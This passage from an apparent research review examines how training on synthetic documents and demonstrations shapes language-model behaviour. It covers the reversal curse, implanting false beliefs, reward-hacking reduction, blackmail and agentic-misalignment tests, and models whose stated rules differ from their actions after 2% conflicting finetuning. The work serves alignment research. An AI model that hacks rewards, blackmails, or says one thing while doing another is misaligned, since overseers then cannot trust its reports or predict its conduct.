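The same paper tested instructions, which are closer to statements about behaviour. One version of the training data used the form "Answer (question) with (answer)", and the other used "Answer with (answer) when you see (question)", which means the same thing to a human reader. Both versions also included demonstrations for 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs. On the remaining 100 pairs, Llama models trained on the first version scored above 80%, and those trained on the second scored below 7%.

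This suggests that behavioural documents should put the situation before the action at least some of the time, because the model will meet the situation first. For example, a document could include "When a user wants a folder cleared, the assistant asks first" as well as "The assistant asks first when a user wants a folder cleared." An experimenter who used only the second wording could get a null result and wrongly conclude that statements don't affect behaviour.

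In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping units such as names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. The method is for model developers, though, and a researcher with a finished model can more easily write each statement in both orders.

### The same facts in training and in the prompt

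The reversal problem largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions. On the invented celebrities, the model was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt. After finetuning, it scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had been answers in its training data.

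Syllogisms gave a less extreme result. The model had to infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. After finetuning on the statements, it made some correct inferences, perhaps because word associations are enough for the easier forms, but it did much better when the statements were in the prompt.

The team also built a larger set of facts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones so that pretraining could not help. Finetuning alone achieved some reversals on this data. A model that has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has another way to infer that eagles are birds. Putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results overall, but had little advantage when the data contained only one fact about a category. The reversal curse therefore seems less absolute when a fact belongs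 to a connected set, which is an argument for writing documents about a whole character or policy rather than an isolated rule.

Lampinen and colleagues improved finetuning by putting the training data in a model's prompt, having the model write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and adding these to the finetuning set. In many cases the finetuned model then outperformed the one with the facts in its prompt. This is useful for developers, but it complicates experiments because some of the added text may already contain the conclusion being tested. The finetuned model then doesn't have to infer it, so a higher score doesn't show that the model generalises further.

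These results differ from those of Slocum and colleagues, in which trained facts did better than prompted ones, because the two teams measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues measured whether a model can draw new conclusions from a fact, which is easier when the fact is in the prompt, while Slocum and colleagues measured whether it keeps to a false fact under pressure. A model can identify a claim as coming from the prompt and set it aside. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that when an ordinary Qwen3-8B model went along with a false fact from a marked part of its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The gap in belief between prompted and trained facts can change, however. After special training, the model named the prompt less often, and on some tests it acted on new facts in the prompt nearly as often as a model trained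 directly on documents about them.

### Statements about what a model does not do

A developer's rules often contain negations, such as "the assistant never deletes files without asking". Models handle negation badly even in a prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a negated question as to the original in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The paper traces this to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer instead of using it to work out what to exclude. When the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer.

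A negated sentence in a training document could fail in a similar way, by strengthening the link between the assistant and the act it is supposed to avoid, but this is a conjecture because Yoon and colleagues studied prompts. The reward-hacking experiment is some evidence against the strongest form of this conjecture, because documents about a Claude that never hacks reduced hacking. However, those documents also described what Claude does instead, so the negation may not have caused the reduction. Both models in the table also reasoned about reward more often after training on the documents, which was not intended. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents which argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The models apparently learned to think about reward as well as to follow the user's intent.

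### Knowing a trait and showing it

Kutasov and colleagues suggest why Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution produced better factual recall than the chats made from them. During pretraining a model learns many true things from documents, which trains it to absorb information in that form. From chats it mostly learns how to use what it has already learned. If the assistant in a chat states something that the model has not seen before, the model may learn that the statement is true, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic.

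Developers usually train a model to predict only the assistant's side of a chat. When Slocum and colleagues did this with chats about their false facts, the implanted beliefs were weaker than with documents. The difference disappeared when they also trained on the user's messages. If Anthropic trained only on the replies, part of its gap could also come from the model learning from less of the text in chats.

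Recall matters here only if it affects the model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. They take this as a sign that the models had internalised some of the content. The correlation is encouraging, but the models differed in how many tokens of documents they had read and partly in which documents these were, so more reading could have improved recall and behaviour separately. They also report in the same post that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the open-ended alignment scores.

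Another of Anthropic's results may help explain why. After the document training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. As in the amnesiac Brad Pitt example, a model can evidently learn a fact about Claude without fully applying it to itself, even when its developers have tried hard to teach it who it is.

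Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. To measure the model's knowledge of these traits, the team asked abstract questions, such as which five principles should govern how language models treat people, and scored the answers against the list of traits. Training on documents improved this score much more than training on chats alone. The early models could recall the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Behaviour improved only after the team revised its documents.

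The revisions suggest what may be missing when a model only recalls a description. Before writing each document, the team specified which trait it should convey, what Gemini would do as a result, and why that action reflected the trait. The team also replaced a short list of traits with a fuller account that explained when one trait should take priority over another. It removed stock plots, especially one in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises Gemini was right. The team suspects these stories sent a muddled signal. It did not test the changes separately, so any of them might have been unimportant.

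The results of the behaviour step can be misleading because training on documents can damage a model's general abilities, as both Hu and colleagues and Google DeepMind found. A model that can no longer use its tools cannot misuse them, and a test that doesn't check for this loss of ability would count the lack of misuse as good conduct.

### Do models discount synthetic documents?

Critics of this kind of training argue that models may learn to recognise machine-written documents and give them less weight, since the documents tend to share habits of style and nothing else in the training data refers to them. A capable model might store their claims as something like fiction. Some critics also speculate that it could come to distrust the developers who produced the documents, but they have no experimental evidence for this.

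There is some evidence that models adjust how much they learn from a text according to its source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) argues that models can learn during training to rely more on text that looks trustworthy. The TechNews experiment also suggests this. If models do make this adjustment, they might learn less from a corpus of invented articles.

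Defenders cite Slocum and colleagues, who tested the idea by rewriting their documents. One version named real, well-known people and institutions, another named invented but believable ones, and a third included no affiliations. The model believed the facts equally strongly in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them clear and consistent with the universe context.

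This is a good reply to the claim that current models discount documents with obscure sources, but it doesn't fully answer it. In the TechNews experiment, the training data showed which outlet was right. Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the sources looked, but all their documents supported the same false fact, so the model had no record of errors to learn from. Both results can be true, because a model may ignore a famous name on an article and still learn to distrust a kind of document that has repeatedly been wrong.

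Some of their other results suggest that models can tell implanted facts from ordinary ones. The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, but a probe trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true facts detected most of them, missing only the most plausible. The second probe may have detected quirks of the documents rather than disbelief, since the documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. But Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the technique might use such quirks to infer that the facts are false.

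The objection seems weaker for statements about a model's own conduct than for false facts about cakes. A document stating that Claude asks before deleting files can become true if training on it works, and a developer can tell the model that the document is synthetic and explain its purpose. Telling the model may do little to weaken the training's effect, since most implanted facts survived even when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false.

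## Statements that contradict the demonstrations

In the chatbot experiments, nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions. At the end of their 2023 paper, Berglund and colleagues proposed testing such a conflict by finetuning a model on demonstrations of good behaviour, giving it slightly different inputs, and checking whether information from elsewhere in its training makes it misbehave. Later that year, Meinke and Evans ran the first direct test of a conflict, using much milder behaviour.

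In all three experiments, the demonstrations follow a pattern, such as refusing every question about a body part. The statements concern particular items that never appear in the demonstrations, and some prescribe an exception to the pattern. The test covers only those items. A statement about knees can therefore contradict only what the model would infer from demonstrations about other body parts, such as ears and elbows. If the model had seen a refusal about knees in training, it could reproduce it, and the test would measure memory instead of generalisation.

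### Infected ears and broken chairs

In the first experiment, Meinke and Evans finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-parameter assistant model. They listed 16 body parts and 16 everyday objects and had GPT-4 write user questions about each, such as how to deal with an infected ear or a broken chair. Both categories used the same question templates, so only the item named in a question showed which category it belonged to. In the demonstrations, the assistant refused every question about a body part, starting with "Sorry", and gave advice on every object, starting with "Sure".

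For each run, the researchers picked four body parts and four objects at random and removed their demonstrations, which left 24. They added statements about those eight items, for instance that chatbots should always refuse to answer questions about a certain topic. GPT-4 phrased each statement in 200 ways, because Berglund and colleagues had found that paraphrases were necessary. The researchers told GPT-4 to mention the topic early in the sentence, which should avoid the reversal problem. The demonstrations began with a system prompt telling the model that it was a chatbot, so it had the information it needed to apply a rule about chatbots to itself.

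The experiment compares models trained on three datasets:

1. Demonstrations only. This model provides the baseline, and it also shows whether the demonstrations really do predict refusals for undemonstrated body parts. Without that check, there may be no conflict to test.
2. Demonstrations plus statements about the undemonstrated items. The difference between this model and the baseline is the effect of the statements.
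3. The same data plus 200 statements that correctly describe items in the demonstrations. These give the model evidence that statements of this kind predict what the assistant does.

The third dataset draws on work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who trained a model on invented names for famous people. Definitions of the names marked with one tag (a random string of characters) always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the data, while those marked with another tag never did. When the model was later trained on new definitions, it made more use of those with the first tag. Meinke and Evans hoped that statements matching the demonstrations would similarly make the other statements influence a model more.

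The baseline models, trained only on demonstrations, chose correctly between "Sorry" and "Sure" 95% of the time on undemonstrated items. Their median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts, so 24 examples were enough to establish a strong pattern.

### Measuring the shift

Meinke and Evans measured the effect of the statements in log-odds, with a sign to show whether the model moved in the direction the statements prescribed. They call this the direction-adjusted effect, or DAE:

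$$\text{DAE}_{i,x,M} = s_{i,x}\left(\log\frac{p_M(y_{+1}\mid x)}{p_M(y_{-1}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_D(y_{+1}\mid x)}{p_D(y_{-1}\mid x)}\right)$$

*i* is the run and *x* is the item in the question, such as a knee. The response *y*₊₁ is giving advice, and *y*₋₁ is refusing. *D* is the model trained only on demonstrations, and *M* is a model also trained on statements. Each *p* is the probability that a model gives the response when a user asks about *x*. The steering parity *s* is +1 if the statements prescribe advice on that item, −1 if they prescribe refusal, and 0 if no statement prescribes either. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat.

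Suppose the statements prescribe advice about knees, and they raise the probability of advice from 1% to 2%. The log-odds rise from log(1/99), about −4.60, to log(2/98), about −3.89. Since *s* is +1, the DAE is 0.70 nats. If the statements instead prescribe refusal for kettles, and the probability of advice falls from 89% to 85%, the log-odds fall from 2.09 to 1.73. Multiplying this change of −0.36 by *s* = −1 gives a DAE of +0.36. Both DAEs are positive because both shifts are in the direction the statements prescribe.

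The researchers compared the model's scores for "Sure" and "Sorry" as the first word, which were usually its two most likely options, instead of classifying whole responses. This takes little compute and detects very small shifts, but it cannot show whether the model went on to give useful medical advice.

Only half of the statements contradict the demonstrations. In each run, the researchers prescribed advice for two of the four undemonstrated body parts and refusal for the other two, and did the same for the objects. This balance is worth copying because training on any 200 sentences might weaken the model's tendency to refuse, which would raise the log-odds of advice for all four body parts. That increase would count as positive for two of them and negative for the other two, so it would cancel out, leaving only the part of the shift that depends on what the statements prescribe.

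However, the average mixes statements that oppose the pattern with statements that support it. A repeat of the experiment should report the two groups separately, since a conflict test is meant to measure the effect of the opposing statements. It should also define the average carefully, because the printed formula for the mean effect sums the items within a run, whereas the text describes averaging them. With eight items, the two results would differ by a factor of eight, and the results only make sense as averages.

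### A shift of 0.58 nats

Over 20 runs, the statements moved the models by 0.58 nats in the prescribed direction (95% confidence interval ± 0.36). With the matching statements added, the effect was 0.42 nats (± 0.36). Meinke and Evans also ran a sign test, which counts only how often the effect was positive. They report *p*-values of 0.1% and 2.1%, which correspond to positive effects in 17 and 15 of the 20 runs on a one-sided test. The matching statements did not strengthen the effect here, but the intervals overlap so much that they may not have weakened it either.

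Meinke and Evans describe 0.58 nats as equivalent to raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%, which overstates the effect. A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by *e*^0.58, or about 1.8, so it raises a probability of 1% to about 1.8%. Reaching 3% would take about 1.12 nats, and even the top of the confidence interval, 0.94 nats, would reach only 2.5%. Even with the higher figure, the researchers judged that the effect would have little practical consequence.

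The same shift would raise the probability of a response from 50% to 64%, and would lower the probability of advice on objects from 89% to about 82%. But the model would still refuse about 98% of the time on body parts.

### Teachers from Luxembourg and Angola

In their second experiment, Meinke and Evans replaced the chat assistant with a simpler task so that they could compare models of very different sizes. Given a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:", the model had to write a short profile that began with the teacher's gender. In the 300 demonstrations, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. They swapped the genders in other runs so that any stereotypes from pretraining would tend to cancel out.

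In each run, the statements covered six countries that were not in the demonstrations, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia. For each pair, they described one country's teachers as almost all women and the other's as almost all men. If Italy was one of the six, for example, one statement might be that hardly any Italian teachers are men, although most of the French and Spanish teachers in the demonstrations were men. The demonstrations included no Asian countries, so the statements about Asian countries had no regional pattern to contradict.

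The models trained only on demonstrations roughly reproduced the 80% and 20% rates for undemonstrated countries in Europe and Africa. Adding statements moved every model in the prescribed direction. The first two rows of this table give the main results in nats, and the others give the results of checks on whether the models were merely associating words:

| | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
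|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about undemonstrated countries | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Matching statements added | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.12 |
| Test on capital cities | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Statements name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Statements avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
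| Profile gives the name before the gender | | | | | 0.87 | |

If the demonstrations put the probability of a woman at 20%, a shift of 0.52 nats raises it to about 30%. A model that fully followed the statements would reach about 90%, a shift of 3.6 nats. The largest GPT-3 model therefore made about a seventh of the full shift.

Llama-2 7B's predictions shifted much further. Its shift of 1.46 nats would raise a probability of 20% to about 52%. That is hard to call small, although Meinke and Evans describe the influence of statements as small overall. These conversions are approximate because the averages in the table include countries where the statements agreed with the demonstrations. Still, the same family of models came close to even odds on teachers, after barely changing its predictions about knees. The Llama models in this experiment went through the data four times instead of once,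 and a fifth of the demonstrations went against the pattern, making them less one-sided. Either difference could explain the larger effect, and the experiments don't separate them.

Matching statements increased the effect in all six models and roughly tripled it in the one with 1.3 billion parameters. This agrees with the findings of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whereas the result with the chat assistant did not. But in four of the models the increase was only 0.12 to 0.15 nats, which is modest given that the statements about many other countries had proved correct in training.

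### Little gain from larger models

Berglund and colleagues had found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions, so Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on statements. They did not find strong evidence of this. Across the four GPT-3 models, which range from about 330 million to 175 billion parameters, the effect rose from 0.31 to 0.52 nats, with a dip in between. With matching statements added, it barely changed with size, at 0.61 nats in the smallest model and 0.64 in the largest. The effect was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 7-billion one, and larger in both than in the largest GPT-3 model. Model family, or how the researchers finetuned it, evidently mattered more than size.

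The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. The chatbot tasks required skills that improve with model size, such as writing German or recalling calling codes. Writing "Male" or "Female" requires almost no skill, so better task performance cannot produce a trend with model size on that task. Larger models may also learn the pattern in the demonstrations faster, which would offset any improvement in their use of statements. Nobody has tested either explanation on this task.

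The scaling result is also noisy. The main result for the largest GPT-3 model, 0.52 nats, is an average over eight runs. In an appendix, Meinke and Evans report 0.69 nats for four runs of the same model. If those four are among the eight, the other four averaged about 0.35. The gap between the two sets of runs would then be as large as the gap between the highest and lowest results for the four GPT-3 sizes, so noise could easily hide a moderate upward trend.

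The sizes are estimates, because OpenAI did not publish them for the models it sold. EleutherAI, a research group, inferred them by comparing the models' benchmark scores with those in the original GPT-3 paper. The scores matched closely, and an error of a few per cent in size would hardly matter over a 500-fold range.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat this part of the experiment exactly. OpenAI withdrew the four models in January 2024 and, according to its *Deprecations* page, ended new finetuning runs on their two replacements on 28 October 2024. Meinke and Evans found an effect of 0.46 nats, plus or minus 0.39, in the larger replacement, davinci-002. A new scaling study would do better to use a family of open models, with the same finetuning settings for every size.

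### Meaning or matching words?

A model could shift in the prescribed direction without using the meaning of a statement. If "Italy" and "female" often appear together in its training text, it may become more likely to write "Female" after "Italy", even if that text is only a list of unrelated words. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model absorbed even the false definitions to some extent, which slightly lowered its scores on test questions. They think the likely cause was this kind of association between words that had appeared close together.

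From the start, Meinke and Evans worded the statements so that simple word association should favour men and women about equally. About half of the statements meant to steer a country towards women say that nearly all its teachers are women, and the rest say that almost none are men. The country's name therefore appears about as often with words for men as with words for women.

They then ran four further checks:

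- They asked the trained models about capital cities instead of countries. A model that had read about Italian teachers now had to write a profile of a teacher from Rome.
- They reversed this, so that the statements mentioned only a country's largest cities and the test asked about the country.
- They replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "men" and "women", so that the exact words the model had to produce never appeared beside the country's name.
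- They moved the teacher's name to the start of each profile. The model then had to pick a name like Maria or Juan, which usually settles the gender, before writing "Female" or "Male".

The last check required generating 1,000 whole profiles for each country, so the researchers ran it only on Llama-2 7B, with a single training run. They excluded outputs in which the model recited the statements about a country instead of writing a profile. More than 90% of the outputs still gave a gender.

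Every effect in the table is positive, and nearly all are statistically significant, but the checks usually reduced the effect, sometimes by a lot. For Llama-2 7B, testing with capital cities reduced it by about three-quarters. In the smallest GPT-3 model, avoiding "male" and "female" cut the effect from 0.31 nats to 0.02, although it returned to 0.31 when the researchers added matching statements. Some of the reduction is reasonable, because what is true of Italy need not be true of Rome, and the models had never seen a profile prompt with a city in it. Some may have occurred because the original effect depended partly on exact wording.

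The checks make it very unlikely that the models were only matching identical words. They are weaker evidence against the models using looser associations, since any language model closely associates "Rome" with "Italy" and "women" with "female". The best evidence against this is the balance between "almost all women" and "almost no men", but that balance was only approximate.

A sharper test would use only the second kind of statement. A model that reads many times that Italy has hardly any male teachers should put more men in its profiles if it relies on word association, and more women if it uses the meaning. A shift towards women would therefore be strong evidence that the model had used the meaning. A shift towards men would be harder to interpret because models handle negation badly, but the original experiment could not have detected it.

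Word order may also have weakened the effect of the statements about teachers. At test time the prompt gives the country and the model supplies the gender. The instructions for GPT-4 in this experiment didn't require the country to come first, and one of the resulting templates mentions male teachers before the country. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, invented name and real person in their definitions, and the model did very poorly whenever the invented name came after the person.

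### Rain in November

The third experiment is a small version of the London weather example. Meinke and Evans finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on 300 weather reports covering January to October, with the chance of rain rising steadily through the year. Statements then described one of the two remaining months as very sunny and the other as very rainy. Over 20 runs, including some with the trend reversed, the statements shifted the model's predictions by 0.34 nats, plus or minus 0.17. Here the researchers correctly convert the shift to a change from 20% to 26%. The interval is probably a little too narrow, as they acknowledge, because it treats two results from the same model as independent.

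It is less clear that the statements contradicted the demonstrations. The chance of rain should have kept rising in November and December, but the model trained only on demonstrations produced rates between those of October and January. The demonstrations left November and December fairly open, so a statement about November may have added missing information more than it contradicted what the model had learned.

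In one variation, the weather alternated, with rain likely in one month and unlikely in the next. The model learned the rates for the ten months it had seen but did not extend the alternation to November and December, and the statements again had an effect (0.33 ± 0.24 nats). A second variation used years instead of months. Here the model extended the pattern to years outside its training data, at least for dates not near 2020, and the effect of the statements disappeared (−0.01 ± 0.22 nats). Adding matching statements here also made no difference.

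Together, the variations suggest that statements work when demonstrations leave a case open and fail when demonstrations settle it, but this can't be a general rule, because the demonstrations about body parts and teachers also carried over to undemonstrated items, and statements shifted those anyway. Such a limit would still be important, and the case with years is the closest of all to predicting London's weather in 2050. The result for years comes from only four runs, however, and its interval does not exclude an effect of 0.2 nats. Meinke and Evans found the result surprising and did not explain it. The effect of statements therefore appeared in all three tasks, but not in every version of them.

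### A systematic effect and an unfinished comparison

The three experiments show that statements can influence how a model generalises even when demonstrations suggest something else. In the chat experiment, though, the demonstrations still determined nearly every response, and Meinke and Evans conclude that statements had the smaller influence. They leave open whether the model combines information from the statements and demonstrations during training or when it answers.

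That comparison is incomplete because no model in these experiments was trained on the statements alone. If such a model readily gave advice about knees, the small effect in the full experiment would mean that the demonstrations had overridden a rule the model could follow. If it ignored the statements, the model would never have learned to act on the rule, and the small effect would be little evidence about conflict. A fourth dataset with only statements would distinguish these cases, as would a recall test, such as asking the model what chatbots should do when a user asks about knees. The paper reports neither for the chat experiment.

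There are good reasons to suspect that the model absorbed little. It had 7 billion parameters and saw the data once, at a low learning rate. Each statement was a single sentence that gave a rule without a reason, and there is no obvious reason for a chatbot to discuss knees but not elbows. The 200 versions of each statement were all paraphrases, and Slocum and colleagues later found that training on paraphrases alone works poorly for getting a model to use a fact in indirect tasks. However, the dataset already had 200 phrasings of each statement and only 24 demonstrations in total. A larger share of statements in the same small dataset might therefore have made little difference, but longer and more varied text could have made more.

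Even if all eight items had received 200 sentences of 15 words each, the model would have trained on only about 24,000 words of statements. Later conflict tests use far more declarative text. For example, one test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used 190 million tokens of documents.

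## Demonstrations that leave the rule open

In the experiments on knees and teachers, the demonstrations suggested an answer to most of the test questions, and many of the statements contradicted that answer. Developers' demonstrations can also be correct but fit more than one rule. An assistant that asks before it deletes anything may have learned to protect the user's files, or to ask a question whenever a request contains the word "delete". Documents could determine which rule the model learns, without having to overcome an opposing pattern.

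Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to study this gap. With ambiguous demonstrations, every example fits two or more rules equally well, and the test uses cases where those rules give different answers. With held-out rules, the documents state all the rules, the demonstrations show only some of them, and the test covers the rest.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used chats in which an assistant states its preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things just as well as one for American things, and they also fit an assistant that only has opinions about cheese. The researchers wrote two model specs that gave different reasons for the preferences, one affordability and the other pro-American values. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B base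 model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then finetuned both identically on the cheese chats.

In tests unrelated to cheese, the model with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model with the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models had the same demonstrations, so the difference must come from the documents.

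The contribution of the cheese chats is less clear, because training a model on many documents about an assistant with pro-American values might make it more pro-American without them. Li and colleagues therefore also trained models on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese chats. On average over four training runs, these models showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats.

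Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and measured the chats' contribution more directly. They calculated an interaction:

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

*T* is a model's score for a trait, and the subscript shows whether the model trained on the cheese chats, the documents, both or neither. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model picks the cheaper item in 50% of cases when trained on neither, 52% when trained on the chats and 60% when trained on the documents. If the two effects added up, a model trained on both would score 62%. If it scores 75%, the interaction is 0.13, which is the part of the effect that depends on combining the two.

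Six models and two values gave twelve interactions to measure. Six were clearly positive, a seventh was marginal, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had an interaction of 0.16 for pro-American values but none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had 0.20 for affordability but none for pro-American values. In three models, the pro-America documents alone produced a higher score than the documents and cheese chats together. One of the three, OLMo, still had a positive interaction, because the chats lowered the score even more in the model that had not read the documents. A positive interaction does not guarantee that the combination gives the highest score.

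Baines and colleagues conclude that there is good evidence that the documents influence the model directly, but that the documents' effect on what it learns from the chats is small and inconsistent at this scale. Their version only approximates the original because some of the original data and scoring code were not public. They also did only one training run per condition.

### Charter or coin

For their main experiments, Baines and colleagues invented a setting, called Dispatch, that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The model acts as a clerk in a fictional sea-trading region and assigns each trading run to one of several crews. It can follow either of two rules.

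The charter has seven clauses. To qualify for a run, a crew needs a skill rating at least as high as the run's difficulty, fewer than three completed runs that week, and any specialty the run requires. Among the crews that qualify, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry rank. The coin rule is much simpler. The run goes to the crew with the lowest total quote, which gives the highest profit because each run earns a fixed payment.

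No clause of the charter concerns cost, so the researchers can make the rules agree or disagree by changing the crews' prices. One of their demonstrations has a run of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill rating of 5 and quotes 405 coins in total. The other four crews have ratings of 2 or 3, too low to qualify, and the cheapest, Uvara, quotes 510. Both rules select Kest. If Kest charged 400 coins for mobilisation instead of 40, its quote would be 765. The charter would still select Kest, but the coin rule would select Uvara, so this version could serve as a test. In the real tests, too, the charter's choice cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

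Training had three stages:

1. Midtraining. A base model read documents about clerks who follow the charter or about clerks who maximise profit, mixed with an equal amount of general text. A control model read only general text, with the same total number of tokens.
2. Instruction finetuning. All the models trained on about 100 million tokens of ordinary chats, which taught them to act as assistants.
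3. Finetuning on the task. The models trained on 8,192 demonstrations of crew assignments. In the ambiguous version, both rules select the same crew in every example, and the response gives only the assignment, without a reason.

The two sets of documents were closely matched. A planning model that had seen neither rule chose the titles, audiences and topics, and one writing model then wrote both a charter version and a coin version from each plan. Any difference between the trained models is therefore unlikely to come from the documents' style.

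An early version of Dispatch had a flaw that would be easy to repeat. The charter did not always determine which crew to choose, and models decided the other cases by price. Even a model that followed the charter fully therefore appeared to be seeking profit.

The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. It was trained four times on about 47.5 million tokens of documents, or 190 million in all. After ambiguous finetuning, the model with the charter documents chose the charter's crew in 90% of test cases, compared with 37% for the control. The model with the coin documents chose the cheapest crew in 92%, compared with 55% for the control. The charter documents therefore had a larger effect (53 points) than the coin documents (37 points).

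The documents also worked in two smaller Gemma 3 models from Google, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. They had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter version, which mostly chose the cheapest crew whatever it had read.

### What 164 examples changed

The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with examples in which the two rules disagreed and the response followed the rule the model had *not* read about. This table shows how often each model chose the crew that fits the documents in that row. The control received the same finetuning but no documents.

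| | Ambiguous only, control | Ambiguous only, with documents | 2% conflicting, control | 2% conflicting, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents, Gemma 12B | 22% | 65% | 8% | 9% |
| Charter documents, Gemma 27B | 43% | 75% | 10% | 5% |
| Charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 5% | 13% |
| Coin documents, Gemma 12B | 69% | 81% | 28% | 26% |
| Coin documents, Gemma 27B | 47% | 84% | 11% | 17% |
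| Coin documents, GLM-4.5-Air | 55% | 92% | 9% | 46% |

In GLM-4.5-Air, the conflicting examples cut charter choices from 90% to 13% and coin choices from 92% to 46%. The model with the coin documents still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's (46% against 38%), although Baines and colleagues describe the result as a reversal in both directions. Its documents raised choices of the cheapest crew by 37 points over the control, both before and after the conflicting examples. In the other five rows, the conflicting examples removed most or all of the documents' effect. More documents barely helped, since GLM-4.5-Air still chose the charter's crew in only 17% of cases after training on a billion tokens about the charter.

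This result is less strange than the small number of examples makes it sound, because the other 8,028 demonstrations fit both rules and only the 164 provide evidence about which rule to follow. The control models, which had no documents to override, also followed the 164. A learner that gave more weight to demonstrations than to documents would follow them too.

It is still a serious problem for developers, because somebody could easily have approved the wrong response in 2% of the examples in a real finetuning set. The conflicting examples also contain far less text than the documents. The paper gives three different sizes for them (45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens), but even the largest is less than a thousandth of the documents' 190 million tokens.

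Even balanced conflicting examples removed most of the documents' effect when 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% followed the charter and 10% followed the coin rule. More of the effect remained in another setting. When Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues on agentic misalignment and reversed 2% of the demonstrations, a Qwen2.5 model misbehaved in 31% of cases with the documents and 65% without them.

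### The same answers in chat

The two GLM-4.5-Air models with charter documents, one finetuned only on ambiguous examples and the other with the 2% of coin examples, were hard to tell apart in conversation. They did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the clauses and listed about as many of the charter's criteria when asked how they would pick a crew. They also gave similar answers to general questions about rules and profit, such as whether a supplier owed the next order under a fairness policy should get it when another is cheaper. But one model followed the charter in 90% of test assignments and the other in 13%.

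A developer who tested only what the models said about the charter would have missed the change. Changing 2% of the finetuning data was enough to produce this gap between words and actions, and Mythos 5 showed a similar one.

When the researchers told Gemma 27B models trained on charter documents to follow the charter, mentioning it only by name, the models did not get significantly better at applying what they knew of it. Listing the rules in the prompt did help. The models could evidently apply rules more readily from the prompt than from training, as Lampinen and colleagues found for facts.

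### Raising the price of the charter

The researchers also tested how much more the crew chosen under the charter could cost before a model stopped choosing it. They fixed the ratio between that crew's quote and the cheapest quote, rather than letting the price difference vary from case to case, and repeated the test at several ratios.

After ambiguous finetuning, GLM-4.5-Air models with charter documents followed the charter at about the same rate whatever it cost. After the 2% of coin examples, the rate fell sharply as the charter's crew became more expensive. Baines and colleagues take this to mean that the conflicting examples made the model more sensitive to price, and that their conclusions don't depend on the prices they chose. The direction of the effect may not depend on those prices, but its size does, so the 13% figure holds only for a particular range of prices.

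The pattern could also come from calculation errors. To find the cheapest crew, the model must multiply a daily rate by the number of sailors and days, add several charges, and compare the totals without writing anything down. It will make more mistakes when the totals are close. The researchers had already widened the price range because models didn't reliably identify the most profitable choice at narrow margins. A model that had switched entirely to the coin rule could therefore appear to follow the charter more often at low premiums just because it was worse at finding the cheapest crew.

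### Two clauses that never decided a case

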